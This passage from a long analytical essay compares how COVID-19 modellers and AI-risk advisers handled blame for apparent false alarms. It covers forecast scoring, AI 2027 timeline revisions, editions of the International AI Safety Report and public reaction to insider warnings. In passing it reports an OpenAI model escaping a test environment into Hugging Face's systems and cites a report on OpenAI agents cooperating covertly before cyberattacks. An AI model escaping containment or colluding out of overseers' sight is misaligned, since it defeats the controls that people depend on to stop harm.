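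Medley's better reply is that an epidemic model has to assume something about future policy, so modellers must guess if they do not know what the government is considering. He says they were in this position until about the end of 2020. Ferguson similarly complains that nobody ever asked SAGE to find the policy that would disrupt life least while keeping the load on hospitals below a stated limit, and that SAGE usually did not know what the government was trying to achieve.

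### What changed in the advice

Ferguson's statement to the inquiry contains the clearest evidence that a missed prediction changed what an adviser said. He calls his July 2021 forecast "ill-advised" and says it taught him to be more cautious in public about future trends. He presents this as a lesson about the limits of forecasting, and that may fully explain his caution, since an adviser who learns that peaks are unpredictable should sound less certain whether or not anyone has blamed him.

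The withdrawals from public roles are weaker evidence. Ferguson stopped attending SAGE in May 2020 because he had broken lockdown rules, not because a forecast had failed, and he stayed on SPI-M-O. After that, his team modelled British policy options only when the committees asked, and it has modelled none since December 2021. Ferguson attributes the shift to modelling on request to gaps in the evidence and the needs of international partners. By 2022, vaccination and a milder variant had also reduced the need for such work.

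Wording did become more careful. *Report 9* used "predict" freely, while by 2021 SPI-M-O was putting explicit disclaimers on its projections. But the two are not directly comparable, because a university team wrote the first and a government committee wrote the second. According to *Chapter 5*, the wording also changed because officials had at first asked modellers to predict the future and gradually learned to ask "what if" questions. The chapter advises their successors that "Modelling is not forecasting".

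The range of scenarios also widened. From November 2020 SPI-M-O regularly showed what would happen if transmission were slightly higher or lower than current estimates, and in July 2021 Warwick replaced a single jump in social contact with gradual changes over different periods. Ferguson says SPI-M-O added the November scenarios to help policymakers judge the effect of new measures. Modellers left out a milder Omicron a year later, which suggests that criticism had not taught them to include milder possibilities.

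SPI-M-O also published consensus statements in place of individual results, and Medley lists "shared responsibility as protection to individuals" among the benefits. This resembles the herding that Scharfstein and Stein described, in which people who are wrong together lose less reputation. But SPI-M-O had already used consensus statements in 2009 and 2014, so blame over COVID-19 cannot explain the practice. Ferguson says consensus was sometimes delayed because several groups had to confirm a result, although he does not think the delay over Alpha affected policy. He also says that pointing out a flaw could seem churlish in meetings of more than 70 exhausted people.

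Open scoring would have made it easier to tell whether modellers changed their approach because they had learned from their errors or because they feared blame. Medley says that the medium-term projections generally "proved reliable" but gives no scores, and *Chapter 5* says that several broad findings held up but does not score the numbers behind them. In the United States, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in a common format, and researchers compared them with what happened and with a simple baseline. Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead. This kind of scoring suits forecasts a few weeks ahead, so it would not have settled the argument over the projection of 510,000 deaths, but it would have shown how often trends like that of July 2021 continued.

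The government kept commissioning modelling as criticism grew, though it did not always follow SAGE's advice. In September 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, heard from scientists whose views differed from SAGE's, and two days later announced weaker measures than SAGE had recommended. Yet in early 2021 the government commissioned several rounds of modelling for its plan to lift restrictions. *SAGE 93 minutes* (2021) records SAGE's advice to set in advance the level of hospital admissions that would trigger further action, which suggests a use for modelling that does not depend on a forecast being right.

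Evidence that blame caused any of these changes is missing. Getting it would take a study like Brooks and Correia's of tornado warnings, but comparing SPI-M-O's ranges and assumptions before and after particular attacks. Nobody appears to have done this. It would also help to know whether modellers' private estimates differed from the published ones.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that the government's response was often "too little, too late", whereas newspapers had accused modellers of exaggerating the threat. The inquiry also found that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020 led to about 23,000 fewer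 deaths in England's first wave.

That figure also comes from a scenario, and it covers only the first wave. Medley warns that a smaller first wave makes later ones larger, and argues that science cannot determine whether the lockdown came too late, because the answer depends on how people weigh deaths against other losses. Ferguson's team extended the calculation to the end of November 2020 and still found 48% fewer deaths with a lockdown a week earlier, so later waves do not seem to cancel the benefit over that period.

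The inquiry's main complaint about the advice itself concerned its scope. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025), Prime Minister Keir Starmer told parliament that the inquiry had found a lack of proper economic and social modelling. Epidemic models cannot be used to weigh deaths from a disease against the harm of closing schools, and *Chapter 5* says that other people were responsible for that analysis. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) lists a recommendation to broaden SAGE by recruiting experts openly. An earlier submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended the existing system, arguing that critics misunderstood SAGE's role, which was to advise and not to decide.

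Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), two long-standing critics of the British response, thought the inquiry had been too gentle with the scientists. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, they complained that the inquiry had not examined why advisers accepted assumptions that proved wrong, such as those about infection without symptoms and about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions. The fatigue assumption was a reason to delay restrictions, so this criticism was closer to accusing advisers of a miss than of a false alarm.

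The UK government responded in 2026 to all 19 recommendations and promised to track its progress on a public dashboard. Future British advisers will know that an inquiry condemned delay and that newspapers mocked pessimism. Nobody can yet say which has affected British advisers more, because they have not had to advise on another pandemic.

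## AI warnings and forecasts checked against events

The dates given in many predictions about AI have already passed, and most of those predictions were about what AI systems would be able to do. The gravest warnings are about harm, and nearly all of them either gave no date or gave one that is still years away. People arguing about whether experts have cried wolf often mix these two kinds of prediction, for example by treating a failed forecast about hospital jobs as evidence against a warning of extinction.

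### Radiologists and GPT-2

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still depend on radiologists. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton admits the mistake. The forecast was wrong, and it would have done harm if medical schools had acted on it.

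In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs on many subjects. The company published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete program that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people remember this as a case where a company called its product too dangerous to release and no harm followed.

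OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI had admitted in February that it was unsure about the decision, and a nine-month delay did the public very little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. The warning was also more early than wrong. Even the science writer Philip Ball, a harsh critic of AI alarmism, lists fraud and political deepfakes among the dangers that AI already poses (Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*).

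### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation and called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies carried on. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Neither the letter nor the statement gave a probability or a date.

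Nothing that has happened since can show whether the signatories were right about the size of the risk. Critics can still argue, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, that the proposed six-month pause would have achieved nothing.

Hinton was more specific in 2023, when he left Google to speak freely. He expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10–20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The forecast period does not end until 2043.

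### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Although the work is usually called a scenario, its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade it as a forecast.

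The forecasters gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but they did not say that it was likelier than not. Their median, the date by which they gave an even chance, was later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the total reaches 50% only at the end of 2029.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives Kokotajlo's and co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

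| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian reported the longer timeline under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, and had wrongly implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The complaint is fair, but Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later in nine months.

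In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 had expected a score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would become about 32, and the scenario's take-off would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

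Forecast dates then began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The sharp change came on 10 November. METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure.

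Less than three months earlier, that result had a probability below 4% under even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

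The update depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model is probably wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they have not worked out why theirs was. The new dates therefore call for caution too, though they will be easy to check. If no such expert-beating AI exists at the start of 2028, an author who gave it a 35% chance of existing by then will have a Brier score of 0.12, and one who gave it 65% will have 0.42 (lower is better).

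The mockery in January 2026 was for having raised an alarm too early, and advisers who feared more of it would have kept their forecast dates late. These authors brought theirs forward within three months and called for an urgent pause in November. However, they run their own organisation and depend less on official approval than a government scientist does.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in late 2022, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so this is a friendly review.

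### Forecasts that expected too little

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concluded that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. He found that AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table shows the main cases.

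| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | about 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
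| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

In the last row, the researchers answered in December 2024, and their example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months later. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

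These misses partly share a cause. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters were unsure whether this would last, so they predicted something between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would have made a forecaster's estimates too low on almost every row. Superforecasters did not always predict the slowest progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

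Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its consequences, and none of the rows measures harm. The record supports people who said that powerful AI was coming soon, but only indirectly supports those who said it would be catastrophic.

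Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. Five of Sentinel's forecasters had earlier given dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The median is 2031 but the average is nearly 2036, so a group's single date can hide a lot of disagreement.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its term for systems roughly as able as the best human experts, would arrive by early 2027, so its forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, though it gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

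### How the choice of cases decides the verdict

A rival scorecard reaches the opposite conclusion to Todd's. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), as it stood on 4 September, listed 11 forecasts, of which five were settled and only one had come true. That was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The four misses were:

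- Hinton's on radiologists
- one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- one by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

All four expected too much too soon. The ledger's stated policy is to log the "loudest public predictions", and people seldom loudly predict modest progress. Todd relied mostly on panels of forecasters answering numerical questions, and such panels tend to stay close to existing trends. Of the ledger's five settled forecasts and the six in the table above, four were too high, six were too low and one was right. The combined set is also not a fair sample, but it shows how easily someone could make either side look foolish with four or five true examples.

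Graders can also disagree about the same events. The ledger lists Altman's forecast about agents as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged AI 2027's claim that AIs would function "more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate, partly because one coding agent was earning Anthropic more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The verdict depends on how many companies must use an agent before it counts as having joined the workforce. As with the climate projections discussed earlier, the only protection is to list the forecasts and the grading rules before anyone knows the results.

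Hinton could be an example of both expecting AI progress too early and expecting it too late. His date for AI overtaking radiologists was too early, but until about 2023 he also thought general AI was decades away, and he has since shortened that estimate. Someone who quotes only the radiology forecast will conclude that he exaggerates.

### The crying-wolf charge

The critics make different accusations. Ball argues that the AI industry's predictions have mostly been wrong, and that working in the industry makes people less reliable because they know little about the wider world their technology will enter. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who called the forecasts of "doomers" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe) "nearly without exception, wrong". Todd's figures are hard to reconcile with Mock's claim if it is about what AI can do. But Mock's examples are mostly political, and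 Marcus uses them to argue that people who warned about uncontrollable machines failed to foresee that warnings might make governments want the technology more.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) complains that AI warnings cannot be proved wrong. He recalls eminent people who expected civilisation to end, including Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more careful. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, those who put the risk of extinction at 10% will be "free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right".

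Mueller is correct that a single forecast of a 10% chance can hardly be refuted. But someone who honestly thinks the chance is 10% has no other way to say so, and Morgenthau's certainty was easier to refute because it was a worse forecast. The list of failed prophecies is also weak evidence that such prophecies always fail, because if one had correctly predicted the imminent end of civilisation, nobody would have been left to write the list. Mueller quotes with approval a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain dangerous inventions. If so, some of the earlier alarm may have helped.

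Campaigners against AI companies suspect that warnings about AI have a commercial motive. Jones, writing for the British group Pull the Plug, uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated criticism that makes a technology sound powerful, and says it leaves the public unable to tell whether a warning reflects a real danger or a coming share sale. Ball's magazine essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly describes extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Yet Ball believes that the people who make these claims are usually sincere, and a researcher who resigns over the danger is unlikely to be trying to promote the technology.

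Sincere warnings can still work as advertising. Marcus argues that a decade of doom talk has enriched the companies it was meant to slow, because investors give them billions more each time. It is hard to tell how much the talk contributed, since investors could also see revenue growing faster than almost anyone had forecast.

### Whether advocates made failed predictions

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, told a conference that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because new systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A supporter of the AI safety movement then looked for specific predictions that AI would cause a catastrophe by a date that had already passed, and asked people on Twitter for examples. She found none in the critics' articles she examined or in the replies.

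Critics mostly cited calls for regulation or a pause, which are not forecasts. They were partly right, though, because some of these calls set their limits too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, arguing that such models might threaten human existence if their aims were badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above that limit, and no disaster followed.

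The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic, and it would miss advocates who avoid giving dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could quickly disempower humanity, has repeatedly declined to give any. Critics have reason to be suspicious when a forecaster can always postpone the predicted disaster, but a person who doesn't know the date is right not to invent one. The supporter said the accusation will be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within about ten years.

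She also answered the argument that people have always feared new technology. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel caused madness, but nobody seems to have made a serious case that trains would end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, fearing it would create a black hole. Physicists explained why it would not. With AI, many of the alarmed people are leading experts in the field. Their expertise is a better reply to the comparison with trains than to Mueller, because several of the failed forecasters he cites were also distinguished.

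### The Coxon and Hubinger statements

In the second week of September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make AI that is far smarter than people behave as intended.

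Coxon described what insiders thought possible by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a minimum probability for a period ending in 2036. These distinctions were soon lost. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responded to a television interview with a headline denying that AI would kill everyone by 2030, a prediction neither researcher had made.

Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed is the easiest to check, and it has held up. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Marcus accepts that Coxon is a good witness to opinion inside the companies, where he had worked for about three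 years. But Marcus doubts that such people know how a hostile machine would use great intelligence to kill everyone, which he says no one has explained well.

When asked on CNN how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. The incident is evidence that models can act against their instructions when people are careless, but that is far less than causing extinction, and the incident gives no basis for a 10% estimate of that risk.

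Ball complains that Hubinger's 10% figure seems "plucked out of thin air", which he says is not how probabilities work. But people in forecasting tournaments also state probabilities by judgement, and their forecasts can be accurate. Tournaments score those forecasts, whereas Hubinger's figure comes without a published record on similar questions, and there may be no similar questions. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", which lends it his prestige but adds no new evidence.

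Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. A former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Other people attacked Coxon himself. Marcus, no ally of Coxon's, lists false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. The same week, the conservative site Townhall ran Bolt's article about Hinton and the radiologists, which used a ten-year-old mistake about hospital staffing against warnings of a quite different kind.

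The size of the audience is harder to explain. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests two causes. One is that many Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building near their homes, so the public was ready to hear bad news about the industry. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

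### Whether the public has stopped listening

Pew Research Center surveys of American adults do not show the fall in concern that a cry-wolf effect from repeated AI warnings should have produced. The share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, and was still 50% in 2025.

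The jump also followed the release of ChatGPT, so the letters may have had little to do with it. The question was about daily life, so a respondent could be worried about a job or a child's homework and still regard extinction as nonsense. Warnings of catastrophe could therefore lose credibility without affecting the total.

The 2026 polls that Lichtenberg cites have the same limitation. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about rising electricity rates. Those people have become warier of the AI industry, but their worry about bills is not evidence that they fear superintelligence. Jones reports that 89% of the British public support regulating AI, which is in tension with his claim that the warnings have dulled people's judgement.

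Officials also still seem to be listening to warnings about AI. On 2 September, the week before Coxon resigned, a survey found dozens of current and former American officials who saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents had served or were still serving in the Defense Department.

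The public has had few clear false alarms to react to, because the dates given in most of the gravest warnings have not yet arrived. In laboratory experiments, even frequent and obvious false alarms lowered trust only a little. A real test of how false alarms affect public trust may come if 2027 or 2030 passes without a disaster, since many people now associate those years with one, whatever the forecasters said.

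In the meantime, audience size is an unreliable guide to whether people have stopped listening to warnings. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril". About a million people saw it in two days, a sixth of Leike's eventual audience. That spring, the smaller audience could have looked like a cry-wolf effect, but seven months later Coxon's post reached a hundred times as many people as Sharma's.

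## How people who advise on AI risk have changed what they say

In late 2025, policymakers blamed experts who advise on AI risk for a false alarm. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August. Sam Altman had boasted that it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject, but many users found it disappointing. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the Obsolete newsletter's introduction to interviews that MIT Technology Review published in December, describes the reaction in Washington. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

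The charge was odd, because it was Altman who had boasted, and a disappointing chatbot is weak evidence about how dangerous a better one would be. It is still a useful test of whether blame for false alarms changes advice. If it does, AI advisers should have become vaguer or quieter after August 2025. Changes they made before then need another explanation, although the milder mockery they had faced for years may account for some of them.

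### The interviews of December 2025

The interviewer spoke to 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Obsolete reports that they remained deeply committed. Most said that over the year they had come to expect dangerous systems slightly later, and some were glad. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a research non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

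These answers count against the idea that ridicule silences people, but the interviewer chose the movement's biggest names, and someone who had given up warning people would be unlikely to be among them. Also, few people would admit to a journalist that mockery had intimidated them.

Several advisers played down dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner said AGI would matter hugely even if it were 30 years away. Leaving the date out of a warning protects the adviser from being proved wrong. But Toner had made a similar argument before GPT-5 came out. In an April 2025 post, shared as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, Toner recalled that one writer in 2016 had needed 8,500 words to justify a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, and argued that such a claim was no longer bold.

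Others in the movement worry about their credibility. According to comments on the forum post *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, the movement could "justifiably" lose credibility for crying wolf if chatbots do not lead to the superintelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky warns about, even if the real danger were only five or fifteen years further off. One commenter, who publicly gives later dates, wished that somebody more prominent would do the same while still saying that superintelligence would kill everyone, but was unsure whether this would help the movement's credibility. Leading forecasters did not take the advice, and in 2026 many moved their dates earlier.

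### Three editions of one report

The International AI Safety Report is the best record of how official advice has changed. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and a panel with nominees from about 30 countries comments on drafts. An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. The table compares their summaries.

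| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future progress | Experts variously expect it to be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Could slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030 |
| Biological weapons | "no strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | One company raised its rating of the risk from low to medium | Several companies added safeguards because they could not exclude the danger |
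| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminal and state-linked groups actively use AI |
| Loss of control | "potential future scenarios" | "hypothetical future scenarios" | "scenarios", with systems improving in relevant abilities |

The statements about future progress come close to hedging, because almost no rate of progress could have proved them wrong. But the writers hedged most openly at the start, before anyone had blamed them. In 2024 Bengio's team explained that in many cases the report did not offer "confident views" because scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The 2026 edition is easier to check because it adds forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that range from stagnation to acceleration.

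The wording on weapons and cyberattacks became more alarming, including during the months when Sacks and others were saying that the warnings had proved wrong. All three editions say that current systems cannot escape human control, but the 2026 summary drops the word "hypothetical". New evidence is enough to explain most of these changes. The 2026 edition, for instance, could cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's leaders (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), gives the same reason for publishing an update between editions.

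One passage did shift slightly in the direction that blame for false alarms would push it. The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early on thin evidence, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait, society could be unprepared, and reducing the harm might even be impossible. The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but makes acting early sound worse, since the measures may now be "ineffective or even harmful", and waiting sound a little better, since it leaves societies "vulnerable to potential risks".

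A few words are weak evidence, because the two editions had different lead writers. The 2026 edition also drops the suggestion that early action might prove unnecessary, which was the closest the passage came to admitting a possible false alarm. A bigger limitation is that the passage, in both editions, describes both errors without saying which is worse, and a policymaker needs that comparison to choose a warning threshold. The writers leave it out deliberately because their job is to inform policy, not to recommend it.

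Politics may also have affected the text. An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the 2025 panel. In 2026 the United States commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, and Bengio did not make clear why. The country had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January, so it may have objected to international bodies in general. Comparing the drafts with the final text would show whether the writers softened anything to keep governments' support.

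### "Dry qualifiers"

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In response, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop readers from going about life normally. Readers might be dead, enslaved, or suffering from side effects such as a major war.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Shlegeris had buried this threat "within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Evan Hubinger's statement that AI could kill everyone seemed to have the opposite fault, because it sounded like a fun fact. Wennerberg thought that only the protesters of Stop AI, whose posters read "AI will kill us all", made the point clearly. Nobody doubts the sincerity of these protesters, some of whom have chained themselves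 to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters.

Shlegeris was not hedging, though, because the post gave a probability and a deadline that will let readers score it by November 2027. The Brier score will be 0.2², or 0.04, if the event does not happen, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does. The event itself is vaguer, because people could argue for years over whether a war was a side effect of misaligned AI. Even so, someone afraid of mockery would be unlikely to publish a forecast that had a one-year deadline and an 80% chance of making them look foolish.

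Wennerberg blames the habits of a community that admires cool, abstract reasoning, and also suspects that its members secretly enjoy the idea of an apocalypse. The first explanation is more convincing. The habits resemble the restraint that Brysse and colleagues saw among climate scientists. Such habits can weaken a warning, because people judge from a speaker's manner whether the speaker believes it.

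Toner prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways that it misleads people. This is a fair point, but the vaguer term also makes a forecast harder to score. The AI Futures Project instead defined its terms, which let critics see that its forecast dates had moved.

### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

The AI Safety Institute, the British body that provided staff for the 2025 edition, had become the AI Security Institute by the 2026 edition. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

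In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Both changes came before GPT-5 disappointed people, so the ridicule that followed cannot have caused them. Fear of looking alarmist about catastrophe also doesn't explain the British case well, because the institute dropped bias from its work, a harm that researchers had already documented, and kept the more speculative dangers. It still supplied staff for the 2026 edition, which has a section on loss of control. That edition also dropped bias, along with privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues said they wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI and to complement a new United Nations panel with a broader remit.

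The American change seems to come more from political hostility to regulation than from a judgement on anyone's forecasts. Such hostility can silence advisers whether or not their predictions come true. Guinea's anger over Ebola figures put similar pressure on WHO in 2014. The September 2026 survey of current and former American officials suggests that many people in Washington were more worried about losing control of AI than official statements implied.

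By the summer of 2026, the American government was treating some of the danger from AI as real. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess what the model could do, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). It had already asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but did not release it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping the framework secret might stop companies from preparing their models for the tests, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the government's warning threshold is sensible and protects officials from blame if the threshold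 is wrong.

### Precautions against dangers that nobody could rule out

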